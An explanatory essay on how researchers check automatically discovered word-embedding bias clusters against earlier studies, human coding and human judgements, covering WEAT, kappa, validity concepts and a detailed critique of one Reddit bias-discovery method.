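# Do automatically discovered bias clusters agree with human coding and earlier qualitative research?

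## Clusters of biased language, and what it means to check them

A bias cluster is a group of words or phrases that are used in similar ways in a body of text and are more closely associated with one social group than with another. Researchers use computers to extract these clusters from newspaper archives, internet forums and text written by language models, then interpret each cluster as a theme. If "gorgeous", "slim" and "pretty" form a cluster associated with "she" and "daughter", a researcher might conclude that the members of a forum discuss women largely in terms of their looks. The method can cover millions of posts, more than anyone could read closely, and can find associations nobody had thought to look for. Because a list of words doesn't by itself establish a bias, researchers have tried to check clusters against earlier studies, the judgements of ordinary people, the categories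 of trained coders and other measures of bias.

### From words to clusters

The methods rest on the distributional hypothesis, an idea from 1950s linguistics that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) illustrates it with "ongchoi", a borrowing from Cantonese that few English speakers know. A reader who sees the word near garlic, rice and salty sauces, where spinach and chard also appear, can guess that it names a leafy green. A computer can make much the same inference by counting neighbouring words. The result is an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word, phrase or text, so that items with similar uses are close together.

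In the simplest kind of embedding each number is a count. Jurafsky and Martin give figures from Wikipedia for how often four words have "pie", "data" or "computer" nearby:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| strawberry | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector. Common words have larger numbers throughout, so the usual measure of closeness, cosine similarity, ignores the size of the vectors and compares only their directions. To compute it, one multiplies the two rows entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both vectors:

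cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The value is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

Most current embeddings consist of learned numbers rather than word counts. The program word2vec, for example, learns to predict whether one word is likely to appear near another, and uses the numbers it learns as the word's vector. Such vectors usually have between 50 and 1,000 entries, and the entries have no clear interpretation. A researcher cannot identify which number in the vector for "nurse" makes it feminine, and can only inspect which other words lie nearby.

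Even the nearness of two words depends on the settings used to build the embeddings. When Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg built embeddings from the two words on either side of each word, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter novels, were things of the same kind, other fictional schools. When they used five words on either side, the neighbours were "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and "half-blood", which come from the same story. A researcher who reads a cluster as a theme is therefore relying on a choice of window size that someone else may have made.

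Clustering then sorts the vectors into groups, usually with an algorithm called k-means. The user chooses the number of groups, k. The program places k centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

The four words above, scaled to equal length, illustrate this. Suppose k is 2 and the starting centres are poorly chosen, with one on "cherry" and the other on "strawberry". In the first round, "digital" and "information" join "cherry" because they are slightly closer to it than to "strawberry"; "cherry" has a few computing neighbours. The centre of this group then moves to a point between its three members, about 0.93 from "cherry". "Strawberry" is only 0.02 from "cherry", so "cherry" joins it in the second round. The third round changes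 nothing, and the program stops with the two fruits in one group and the two computing words in the other.

Some bad starts are not corrected in this way, and the user chooses k, so a user who asks for three groups will get three. A common remedy is to run the algorithm many times from random starts, with different values of k, and keep the grouping with the best silhouette score, which is high when items lie close to their own group and far from the next one. *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities* (Ferrer-Aran, van Nuenen and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach in a method developed at King's College London. The silhouette score does not measure whether a reader would find the groups meaningful.

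### Testing a bias named in advance, and discovering one

The best-known way of measuring bias in embeddings involves no clustering. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), here called the association test. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words at speed and respond faster when the pairings they have to make match associations they already hold. Most people, for instance, are quicker when flowers share a button with pleasant words than when insects do. Caliskan and her co-authors put cosine similarity in the place of reaction time. For a word w and two sets of words A and B, the association is

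s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

If the word "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.40 to a set of female words and 0.25 to a set of male words, its association with the female set is the difference, 0.15. The full test adds up these scores for one set of target words, subtracts the total for a second set, and calculates how often a random division of the same target words would produce a larger difference. Dividing the difference between the two sets' average scores by the standard deviation gives an effect size, which cannot exceed 2.

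The vectors came from a crawl of the web containing 840 billion words. Flowers were more closely associated with pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the original experiment on 32 people. Male names were closer to career words and female names closer to family words, with an effect size of 1.81, compared with 0.72 among some 39,000 people who had taken the human test online. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of effect sizes directly, because the "subjects" of their test are words and not people. They do claim that every association they tested went in the same direction as in the human data.

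They could make that claim because the human results came first. In an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) stress that they never invented a word list and always took the words from the psychological study they were replicating. Each test result could therefore be checked against an outside standard, but the method was limited to questions that psychologists had already asked.

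"Bias" also has a broader meaning in this work than in ordinary speech. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post announcing the draft, uses the word in a morally neutral sense that covers prejudices, harmless preferences and facts about the world. The same embeddings tracked the share of women in 50 American occupations with a correlation of 0.90. A female association for "nurse" may therefore reflect a stereotype, the make-up of the profession, or both, and we can't tell which from the cosine alone.

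Ferrer-Aran and colleagues distinguish attesting biases, which is what the association test does, from discovering them. To discover biases, the user supplies only the group words, which stand for each social group, such as "she" and "daughter" for women and "he" and "son" for men. The program scores the rest of the vocabulary by how much closer each word lies to one group than to the other, then clusters the words that stand out. The researchers justify this method by arguing that online communities have their own norms and vocabularies, which an outsider listing stereotypes could not anticipate.

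Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, also work without group words, and instead cluster people's first names to find the groups. They point out that an expert based in the United States might never think of testing for caste, and so would miss a bias against certain Indian surnames. When they sorted names from American birth records into twelve clusters, one consisted of evidently Israeli names, a group that few researchers would have defined in advance for an American dataset.

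Unlike the association test, automatic discovery does not start with an outside standard for checking its results. If a program returns "nurse", "midwife" and "carer" in one cluster and "gorgeous", "slim" and "pretty" in another, whoever reads the lists supplies the labels "caring work" and "looks". Neither label is based on a psychological experiment, so the outside standard has to come from another source after the clusters have been found.

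### What human readers produce

One standard for checking the clusters is human coding, in which trained people assign texts to categories by following written rules. These rules and the definitions of the categories make up the codebook. *Using a Blended Approach to Thematic Analysis*, an article on research with imprisoned fathers, describes the codebook as a guide that keeps sorting consistent from start to finish. A codebook for a forum might define "objectification" as any post that values a woman only for her appearance, give two or three examples, and explain how to code jokes and quotations from other people's posts. Two coders then work through the same posts separately. Their inter-coder reliability is the extent to which they assign the same categories.

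Qualitative researchers interpret texts or interviews by close reading, without first reducing them to counts, and usually report a set of themes. The word "theme" causes much confusion. *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis* (Braun and Clarke, 2024) separates themes from topic summaries. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the psychologists behind one of the most cited methods in qualitative research, reviewed 31 health papers that drew on it. A topic summary collects everything the participants said about a subject, such as the barriers to a policy, whereas a theme in their sense makes a point and connects observations through a single central idea. *Exploring Participants' Experiences of Digital Health Interventions With Qualitative Methods* repeats their rule of thumb: if the researcher could have written down the theme before analysing the data, it is a topic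 summary.

One of the examples Braun and Clarke praise comes from a study of a health programme in Irish "Men's Sheds", community workshops for men. The theme was that taking part had changed what the men thought it meant to be healthy as a man. A clustering program run on the same interviews might well group "doctor", "clinic" and "check-up". It would be unlikely to produce the theme, which is a claim about what the men meant, and which different men could have expressed in quite different words. By Braun and Clarke's standard, then, a cluster of words is at best raw material for a topic summary.

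The gap is widest where writers express an attitude towards what they describe. In a comment on the Princeton post, reader Harald Korneliussen observed that a rant about the association between men and programming would probably strengthen that association in any embedding trained on it. Word2vec and similar models give each word a single vector, which averages its approving, quoted and mocking uses. Newer models compute a different vector for a word in each context, and embeddings of whole phrases or posts also keep more of the surrounding meaning. This narrows the gap, but grouping similar posts still doesn't produce a claim about them.

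Qualitative researchers also disagree about whether coders should aim to agree. In what Braun and Clarke call coding-reliability approaches, themes are assumed to exist in the data already, so two coders who find the same themes have shown that the analysis is accurate. Braun and Clarke's own approach, reflexive thematic analysis, treats themes as something researchers develop through their own, openly subjective reading. One paper they commend calls it "illogical" to demonstrate coding reliability under this approach.

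The conclusions we can draw from a comparison with clusters depend on the type of qualitative analysis. A researcher can count matches between clusters and a codebook, but has to judge whether a cluster's list of words means the same thing as a theme from a reflexive study, and that judgement is also an interpretation.

### Reliability and validity

In *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) borrow terms for such comparisons from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures things nobody can observe directly. They call the thing to be measured the construct, and the observable stand-in for it the operationalization. Intelligence is a construct, and an IQ test is one operationalization of it. In a study of bias clusters, the construct might be the stereotyping of women in a forum, and the clusters would be its operationalization.

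A measure is reliable to the degree that it is free of random error. In practice, a reliable measure gives consistent results across coders, runs and samples of comparable text. Embeddings are not perfectly reliable. Jurafsky and Martin note that word2vec starts from random numbers and can produce different vectors from the same texts, and that a single document can noticeably shift the results. They recommend training several embeddings on resampled documents and averaging the results.

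Validity is the degree to which a measure captures its intended construct, and consistency does not guarantee it. Van der Wal and colleagues give the example of a test made up entirely of copies of one question, which would be perfectly consistent however bad the question. Similarly, a researcher who fixes the random starting point of k-means will get identical clusters from the same vectors every time, so this stability is not evidence that the clusters are valid.

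Less trivial cases are harder to spot. German nouns have a grammatical gender, which need not match any social stereotype, and van der Wal and colleagues give it as an example of something a gender-bias measure might pick up by mistake. A program that grouped German words by grammatical gender could be reliable, returning the same clusters from every sample of text, but it would be measuring grammar rather than bias.

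Evidence of convergent and discriminant validity helps detect such mistakes. Convergent validity is the degree to which a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct. Discriminant validity, which van der Wal and colleagues call divergent validity, is the degree to which it is unrelated to measures of different constructs. If clusters capture stereotyping, forums with stronger clusters should also contain more posts that coders mark as stereotyped, and cluster strength should not simply follow grammatical gender. Looking only for agreement does not test the second expectation.

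The other measure, or criterion, may itself be faulty. Van der Wal and colleagues make this point about the Implicit Association Test, which was the criterion for the association test and whose validity psychologists dispute.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

A comparison with coders also needs a measure of agreement, and the simple percentage is misleading when what they are looking for is rare. Suppose a coder reads 100 posts and marks 10 as stereotyping women. A program separately marks the 10 posts that contain the most words from a bias cluster. Five posts are on both lists.

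| | Program marks | Program does not mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder marks | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Coder does not mark | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The coder and the program agree on 90 of the 100 posts (5 that both marked and 85 that neither marked). But two unrelated processes that each marked a tenth of the posts would agree on 82% of them by chance, because both would mark 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both would skip 81% (0.9 × 0.9).

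Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement. As *Measuring agreement among several raters* sets out, it divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. A program that marked no posts would also agree with this coder 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

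A kappa of 0.44 counts as "moderate" on a scale by Richard Landis and Gary Koch that researchers often use, where the moderate range runs from 0.41 to 0.60. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study of how consistently doctors classify shoulder fractures, uses the scale but notes that its categories are arbitrary. Kappa also depends on how common the category is, as *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells* notes in a study of labelling cells in tumours. If coder and program each marked 50 of the 100 posts and had 45 in common, they would still agree on 90, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80. A kappa for a rare kind of post is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how rare such posts are.

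Kappa measures reliability when it compares two coders who share a codebook, but something closer to convergent validity when it compares a coder with a cluster, because the program did not use the codebook. Van der Wal and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier study that treated several bias measures as though they were raters following the same instructions. Frequent disagreement among coders also limits how well any cluster can agree with them, though statisticians can partly correct for this. Finally, kappa can be calculated only when both sides use the same categories. Because clusters have no names, researchers sometimes use scores such as the V-measure, which compares two groupings of the same items regardless of what the groups are called.

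### Four views of a valid check

Researchers disagree about what bias clusters should be compared with. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues use earlier findings, and count it as evidence for a method if it recovers biases that other studies have documented. Swinger and colleagues ask people, reasoning that members of a society can say which associations are stereotypes in it. Researchers from content analysis prefer to compare clusters with the categories of trained coders who follow a codebook. Van der Wal and colleagues want researchers to define the construct first, so that they can say beforehand which other measures a valid measure of it should agree with and which it should not.

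## Checking clusters against what earlier studies found

One way to test a program that discovers bias clusters is to check whether it finds associations that earlier researchers have documented. If it finds them without being told what to look for, there is some reason to trust it on texts that nobody has studied.

Four researchers at King's College London make this case in two papers. *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit* (Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues, 2020) is a conference paper that describes a first version of the method. The same team's journal paper, which gives the first author's surname in full as Ferrer-Aran, revises the method and repeats the checks. The two versions select and group words differently, so their counts can't be combined.

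The approach has several strengths. The user supplies only group words, so nobody can have entered the expected themes into the program. The theme names come from a dictionary that linguists at Lancaster University compiled for other purposes. UCREL, the research centre that produced it, first applied it to interview transcripts and later to software engineering documents. The team also tried the method on forums where they expected different results, and checked whether the clusters persisted when they changed the data and the settings.

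### From group words to labelled clusters

In the journal version, the team first trained word2vec on a forum's comments. The main example is r/TheRedPill, a Reddit forum that describes its subject as "sexual strategy" for men. The team used 2.8 million comments from 2012 to 2018, about 150 million words. After dropping words that occurred fewer than ten times, they had a vocabulary of 59,712 words and gave each one a vector of 200 numbers.

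The program then averages the vectors of eight women's words (sister, female, woman, girl, daughter, she, hers, her) to get a centre c₁, and does the same with eight men's words to get c₂. The bias of a word w is the difference between two cosines:

B(w) = cos(w, c₁) − cos(w, c₂)

A positive value means that the word leans towards women. The choice of formula seems to matter little. When the team tried a measure from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), about 277 of the 300 adjectives most biased towards women stayed on the list, judging by the overlap they report.

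Bias alone favours rare words. "Tactician" was among the adjectives most biased towards men in the conference paper, although it occurred only 29 times in six years of comments, and word2vec's vectors for such words are unstable. The journal version therefore multiplies bias by a score for frequency, and calls the result salience:

Sal(w) = (1 − (R(w) − 1) / (|V| − 1)) × B(w) / max B

Here R(w) is the word's frequency rank, with 1 for the most common word, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and max B is the largest bias in it. The team use ranks because a few words are so much more common than all the others that raw counts would swamp the bias. Putting figures from the conference paper into the formula shows the effect:

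| Word | Leans towards | Bias | Frequency rank | Frequency score | Bias × frequency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bumble | women | 0.245 | 8,778 | 0.85 | 0.209 |
| casual | women | 0.224 | 1,834 | 0.97 | 0.217 |
| tactician | men | 0.229 | 38,426 | 0.36 | 0.082 |
| legendary | men | 0.183 | 11,481 | 0.81 | 0.148 |

"Casual" moves above "bumble", and "legendary" moves above "tactician". Dividing by the largest bias rescales the last column without changing the order of words biased in the same direction.

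The program keeps nouns, adjectives and verbs whose salience is at least four standard deviations above the average for the vocabulary. In the conference version, the team set the cut-off by hand after looking at the distribution. The program then runs k-means separately on the women's words and the men's words, with 200 restarts, and picks each grouping by its silhouette score.

The program then filters the clusters by running the association test on every pair of a women's cluster and a men's cluster. It keeps a cluster only if the cluster's link to its own group words is statistically significant against all of the other group's clusters, after correcting for the number of tests.

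The last step names each cluster after the most common category among its words. The categories come from the UCREL Semantic Analysis System (USAS), which assigns words to groups such as "Kin" or "Power, organizing". According to its guide, *Introduction to the USAS Category System* by Archer, Wilson and Rayson (2002), the dictionary has nearly 37,000 entries and 232 categories in 21 broad fields.

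### What the program found on Reddit

On r/TheRedPill, the program selected 216 words for women and 194 for men, and sorted them into 93 and 102 clusters, an average of 2.3 words per women's cluster and 1.9 per men's cluster. The largest women's cluster had ten words and the largest men's cluster had eight, so at least 16 of the men's clusters must have contained a single word. The team calls each cluster a "concept", but that term is too strong for a pair of words, whose label depends on one or two dictionary entries.

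Among the women's clusters, 26.3% had a label for intimate or sexual relationships, 12.3% for clothes or appearance, and 7% for objects. Among the men's, 15.8% had a label for power, 14% for violence or crime, and 10.5% for warfare. These shares evidently leave out some clusters, since 26.3% of 93 is not a whole number. The most frequent women's cluster was named after the word "sex", and one of the most strongly biased was named after "slut". Men's clusters included "leader", "genius" and "killing".

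Ferrer-Aran and colleagues conclude that the forum objectifies women and describes men in terms of power, in line with earlier social science on the community's hostility to women. They write that their models' ability to isolate these issues "indicates their reliability in replicating existing theory". In measurement terms, this is a claim about validity rather than reliability.

The match with earlier studies is easy to see in the women's clusters but takes more interpretation in the men's, where the largest category was personal names (33%). The team interpret one cluster, which contains both "trump" and "obama", as a set of role models associated with leadership. That may be right, but forum users could also mention presidents because they are in the news. The team did not specify in advance which labels would count as a match or a failure, so readers cannot score the comparison.

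A second forum provides a better test. In the conference paper, Ferrer and colleagues ran the earlier version of the method on r/dating_advice, which has a similar subject but bans sexist remarks, so they expected weaker gender stereotypes there. On r/TheRedPill, "Judgement of appearance" was the third most common label for women and the 40th for men. On r/dating_advice it ranked sixth for women and second for men, and the label for sexual relationships was missing from the women's top ten. The program evidently doesn't find sexual objectification in every text about dating, which is modest evidence of discriminant validity.

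The same comparison exposes a weakness in the method. The team clustered the 200 adjectives most biased towards each gender, and a fixed number of words will always produce clusters, however faint the biases. On r/dating_advice, the most common labels for women were "Quantities" and "Geographical names", which hardly form a theme. The men's clusters included one with only "abusive" and another with "miserable" and "depressed". The team concluded that the forum seemed slightly biased against men, but people asking for advice about a bad relationship would use the same words.

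The third forum, r/Atheism, had no earlier findings to match. The team compared Islam with Christianity in 8.7 million comments from 2008 and 2009, and give only their own reading of the comments as a reason to suspect bias. The journal version found 188 clusters for Islam and 178 for Christianity, with averages of 2.7 and 2.1 words:

| Label | Share of Islam clusters | Label | Share of Christianity clusters |
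|---|---|---|---|
| Names of people, places and other things | 39% | Religion | almost half |
| Warfare | 20.8% | Personal names | 13.1% |
| Calm/violent/angry | 14.3% | Speech acts | 9.3% |
| Crime | 10.4% | General ethics | 6.5% |

One Islam cluster combined "violence" with "terrorism", "jihad" and "extremism". Ferrer-Aran and colleagues say this suggests Islamophobia, but that establishing it would require reading the words in context. They also conclude that the forum's users discuss Islam in terms of people and news events, and Christianity in terms of theology.

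The group words may account for part of that contrast. The list for Islam, which the team took from earlier work, includes "emir", "sultan", "ayatollah", "sheik", "turban" and "veil". The list for Christianity includes "salvation", "resurrection", "trinity" and "gospel", but no words for rulers, clergy or clothing. Words near "sheik" and "ayatollah" are likely to concern politics, and those near "resurrection" doctrine, whatever the forum's members think of either religion. One of the Islam clusters the team discusses consists of "omar", "ahmed" and "sheikh", a variant spelling of the group word "sheik". A close reading of r/Atheism might have shown whether the contrast was real.

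### A filter that removed nothing

All these clusters had passed the association test, and in the journal paper the team report its p-values as evidence that each cluster is strongly tied to its group. The p-values ranged from 0.0012 to 0.015 on r/TheRedPill and were no higher than 0.0003 on r/Atheism. If the program compared every cluster with every cluster on the other side, it made 9,486 comparisons on r/TheRedPill, 33,464 on r/Atheism and 280,416 in Google News (the journal paper's third collection of text), and none failed.

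Such a result would be remarkable if the test were independent of the selection. It is not, because the program chose the words by their cosines to the group words, and the association test then measures their cosines to the same group words. The two scores are almost the same quantity. If every vector has length 1, the average cosine between w and the women's words equals the cosine between w and their centre, multiplied by the length of that centre. The score in the association test therefore becomes

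s(w) = |c₁| cos(w, c₁) − |c₂| cos(w, c₂)

When the two centres have similar lengths, this is the bias B(w) multiplied by a constant.

The salience threshold makes a pass even more likely. The frequency score can't exceed 1, so a word with a salience of 0.4, for example, must have a bias at least 0.4 times the largest in the vocabulary. If the threshold means that every selected word has a bias of at least 0.10 towards its gender, then selection alone guarantees that the average biases of any women's cluster and any men's cluster differ by at least 0.20.

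The filter would not remove even clusters made of noise. If each of the forum's vectors were replaced with random numbers, some of the almost 60,000 words would happen to lie closer to the women's words than to the men's. The program would pick out those words, and the association test would find most of them significantly associated with women. A p-value is meaningful only if the words were chosen independently of the quantity being tested, as they were when Caliskan and her co-authors took theirs from psychology experiments. Swinger and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how strong an association the same search would find after a random rotation of the vectors.

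The associations may still be real, since there is independent evidence that words which lean towards one gender also resemble one another in other ways. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 1,000 most gender-biased words in an embedding and had a program sort them into two clusters, which matched the words' gender bias with 99.9% accuracy. The same objection applies to this figure, because the researchers had selected the words by gender. But when they repeated the test on vectors from which other researchers had removed the direct association with gendered words, the match was still 92.5%. "Nurse" was no longer close to explicitly feminine words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

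So the grouping of words contains information that the cosine used to select them does not, but some of it has little to do with gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean towards men but would be similar anyway because both belong to mathematics. The closeness of words within a cluster is therefore not evidence of a stereotype.

### Half the comments, other settings

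The stability tests do more than the filter to rule out noise. For each forum, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues drew four random samples of half the comments, trained new embeddings on each, and ran the whole method again. They compared the sets of labels with the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared labels by the size of the smaller set:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

On r/TheRedPill, the average overlap with the original labels was 0.83 for both women and men. If each run had about 14 labels per gender, as in a related comparison, then about 12 of them recurred. The overlap between women's and men's labels stayed small. Random vectors would not produce this pattern, because each new set would put different words near "she" and "daughter".

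The team then changed one setting at a time. The results changed little when they counted three or five words on either side of each target word instead of four, trained for twice as many rounds, or restarted k-means more or fewer times. Shortening the vectors to 100 numbers had the largest effect of any training setting. Lowering the salience threshold from four standard deviations to two also changed the labels, since it let in many weaker words. The labels for women and men remained clearly different in every run.

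Ferrer and colleagues ran similar tests on the conference version. They trained models on ten half-samples and found that the labels kept similar relative ranks for women and men. When they varied the number of clusters, on average seven of the ten most common labels stayed the same. Raising the minimum number of occurrences from 10 to 100 removed more than half the adjectives, but 19 of the 20 leading labels still leaned towards the same gender.

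These results show that the labels don't depend on one particular sample or setting. They are weaker evidence about the clusters, because the overlap coefficient compares only sets of labels. Two runs could both produce the label "Judgement of appearance" for clusters that have no words in common. The coefficient can also be high when the sets differ in size. A run with only five labels would get the maximum score of 1 if all five were among another run's 14.

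Repeated runs also cannot reveal an error that they all share. Archer and colleagues list "bumble" as a typical word for spoken communication, alongside "chat" and "blurt". On r/TheRedPill, Bumble is a dating app, so the dictionary will put it in the wrong category however many samples of the forum are drawn. The software that picks out adjectives for the conference version has a similar problem. When the team checked it by hand on 100 posts, they agreed with it on 71.1% of adjectives and 81.3% of nouns.

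Slang is also hard to label because USAS has no entry for words such as "dateable" and "fugly". The conference version therefore gave any unlabelled cluster the label of its nearest neighbour. It labelled the one-word cluster "interracial" as "Relationship: Intimate/sexual" because the word was close to "lesbian" and "bisexual". Even if this rule gives the same answer every time, it can inflate a category the researchers are interested in.

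### Known biases in Google News

The most systematic comparison with earlier findings used an existing word embedding trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. Earlier researchers had found that this embedding associates women with family and the arts, and men with careers, science and maths. Ferrer and colleagues repeated the association tests and got significant results for all three contrasts: career against family, maths against arts, and science against arts.

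The pattern is a robust criterion because it doesn't depend on one set of short word lists. In *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018) replaced some of the lists with much larger ones from a psychological dictionary. They still found maths and science words closer to men, arts words closer to women, male names closer to work, and female names closer to family.

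The King's College team compared their clusters with these findings by matching each of the old word lists to one or two USAS categories and counting the clusters with those labels. For the conference version, they grouped the 5,000 most biased nouns and adjectives for each gender into 750 clusters per gender. For the journal version, they used the salience threshold, which selected 1,545 words for women and 1,271 for men, and grouped these into 508 and 552 clusters respectively.

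| Topic | USAS categories | Expected to lean towards | Conference version, women / men | Journal version, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | Money & commerce in industry; Power, organizing | men | 24 / 38 | twice as many for men |
| Family | Kin; People | women | 38 / 19 | three times as many for women |
| Arts | Arts and crafts | women | 4 / 1 | five times as many for women |
| Science and maths | Science and technology in general; Mathematics | men | 0 / 1 | 1 / 3 |

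Every row goes in the expected direction in both versions, but some rows are stronger evidence than others. If each cluster were a coin toss, a split of 38 to 19 or more in favour of women would occur about 1% of the time, four or more out of five 19% of the time, and three or more out of four 31% of the time. One cluster against none is no evidence. The result for family is solid, the one for career is fairly good, and the rest could easily be luck.

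A more serious difficulty is that the team chose the categories themselves. They based the choice on the word lists and the category descriptions, and published it so others can check it. The association test's list for "arts" consists of poetry, art, sculpture, dance, literature, novel, symphony and drama. In USAS, however, dance comes under entertainment, and music and drama have categories of their own. Archer and colleagues give "crochet" and "knit" as typical examples of "Arts and crafts", and the journal paper reports "knitting" and "crochet" as the women's words. The program found an association between women and needlework, which is also a stereotype, but not the one the association test measured.

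"Career" raises a similar problem. The closest match would have been the USAS category "Work and employment", which includes the word "career". The team instead chose the whole field of money and commerce, which also covers debts, prices and shopping, and added "Power, organizing". Power was already one of the labels that most clearly distinguished men from women in Google News, so including it made a male majority more likely.

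The original "family" list was gender-neutral, with words such as "home", "parents" and "cousins". The clusters contain "niece", "brides" and "birthmother" for women, and "dad", "nephew" and "patriarch" for men. Bolukbasi and colleagues set aside words like these, which have a gender by definition, and look for bias only in the remaining vocabulary. By their standard, the closeness of "niece" to "she" reflects the word's meaning, not bias. The same applies to "chairwoman" and "manageress" under career. The imbalance between 38 and 19 could still be informative, because English has plenty of words for male relatives too. But the category "People" has a subcategory for words about females, which was the fourth most common label among the women's clusters and did not appear among the men's. Neither paper specifies whether the family count includes this subcategory, and if it does, part of the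 result was true by definition.

Finally, the check covers only a small part of the output. The four rows account for at most 125 of the conference version's 1,500 clusters, or about 8%. In the journal version, 273 of the women's clusters and 260 of the men's had no label, together half of the total. Recovering a known bias shows that the program can find some of the biases present, but not how many of the other clusters are spurious.

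Other research supports some of the other clusters. "Clothes and personal belongings" was the third most common label for women in the conference version and the 20th for men. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast in newer embeddings, with "blouse" and "lingerie" at the female end of a scale and "justify" and "vindicate" at the male end. That study did not use clustering, and it selected words that were concrete as well as female, which favours garments.

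### Two standard tests that failed

The known biases were less useful as a criterion on r/TheRedPill, the forum the method was meant for. Ferrer and colleagues ran the standard association tests there before clustering. Men were significantly closer to career words and women to family words (p = 0.013). The expected links between men and science and maths (p = 0.411) and between women and the arts (p = 0.366) did not appear.

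The team take this as support for their approach. They argue that any gender biases in r/TheRedPill are of a particular kind that word lists from mainstream psychology will miss. This is plausible, since a forum about dating has little reason to mention algebra or sculpture, and a non-significant result does not prove that there is no bias.

The argument is lopsided, though, because agreement with the older tests counted in favour of the clusters in Google News, and so did the older tests' failure on r/TheRedPill. For the comparison to be a real test, the team needed to say beforehand which result would count against the method. The failures also limit how far the Google News result applies to the forum. The Google News embedding was trained on roughly 670 times as much text, in standard newspaper English that a general dictionary can label, so success there is weak evidence that the method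 works on 150 million words of slang.

Ferrer-Aran and colleagues also reply that earlier researchers tested "arbitrary biases" and never claimed that these were the strongest ones in the data. A real association between men and maths may be too weak to pass the salience threshold, so its absence from the clusters would not be an error. The team add that the program found biases about physical appearance in Google News that nobody had tested. This is a fair defence against the charge that the program misses biases, but it also weakens the case for trusting the clusters. If the older biases were an arbitrary selection, recovering them is little evidence about the strongest clusters, which researchers are most likely to report.

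The team's last reply is that the method needs a person to interpret its output. The journal paper's example is the cluster "casual", whose words score as positive although they belong to talk of sexual conquest. The team describe their findings as useful to social scientists but not as conclusive evidence of stereotyping. This is more cautious than the claim about replicating existing theory, and it changes what needs checking. The Google News comparison counted dictionary labels, and no one read the clusters in context. On r/TheRedPill, the researchers who had built the method interpreted the clusters themselves, and they already knew what the earlier studies had found.

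## Asking people whether the associations are stereotypes

People who build a discovery method and already know what earlier studies found are not well placed to judge its output. Another option is to ask people who had no part in the research. A stereotype is a belief about a social group that many people in a society share, so researchers can't tell from a vector or a list of older studies whether a new association is a stereotype. People who live in the society can tell, because they have heard what others say about each group, even if they don't believe it themselves.

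People can also judge associations that nobody has studied before, which are what a discovery method is supposed to find. Asking them also reduces the influence of the researchers' own views. In *StereoTales*, a study of stories written by language models, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) decline to label any results as stereotypes themselves, because doing so would bring their own biases and cultural assumptions into the analysis.

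### From first names to associations

The approach goes back to Swinger and colleagues. Their program discards American first names that are also ordinary words, such as "May" and "Virginia", and sorts the rest into 12 groups with k-means. The program has no information about the people with these names, but when the researchers added birth statistics, they found that the groups differed by gender, age and race. In the Google News embedding, the group with Miguel, Deisy and Emilio was 70% Hispanic. The group with Janice, Jeanette and Mattie was 98% female, with an average birth year of 1968.

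A separate run of k-means sorts the 30,000 most common lower-case words into 64 categories, such as food, occupations and sports. Within each category, the program assigns every word to the nearest group of names and gives it a score:

score(w) = (X̄ᵢ − μ) · (w − Āⱼ)

Here X̄ᵢ is the average vector of the names in group i, μ is the average over all 12 groups, and Āⱼ is the average of the words in category j. Subtracting μ removes what all names have in common, and subtracting Āⱼ removes what all words in a category, such as food, have in common. A food word scores highly for a group only if its difference from the average food word points in the same direction as the group's difference from the average over all groups.

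The three highest-scoring words become the group's association in that category. For food, the program returned "tortillas, salsa, tequila" for Miguel's group and "cookbook, baking, baked goods" for Janice's. Each category therefore produces an association test with up to 12 groups instead of the usual two.

### Testing the search against random rotations

Because the program picks the highest-scoring words, Swinger and colleagues compare each score with the scores the same search produces when names and words are unrelated.

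They create such data by applying the same random rotation to all the name vectors and leaving the word vectors unchanged. The rotation preserves the angle between any two names, so Miguel is still as close to Emilio as before, and the 12 groups remain intact. The word categories don't change either. Only the alignment between names and words is lost, so Miguel's group may now point towards pasta, or towards no food in particular.

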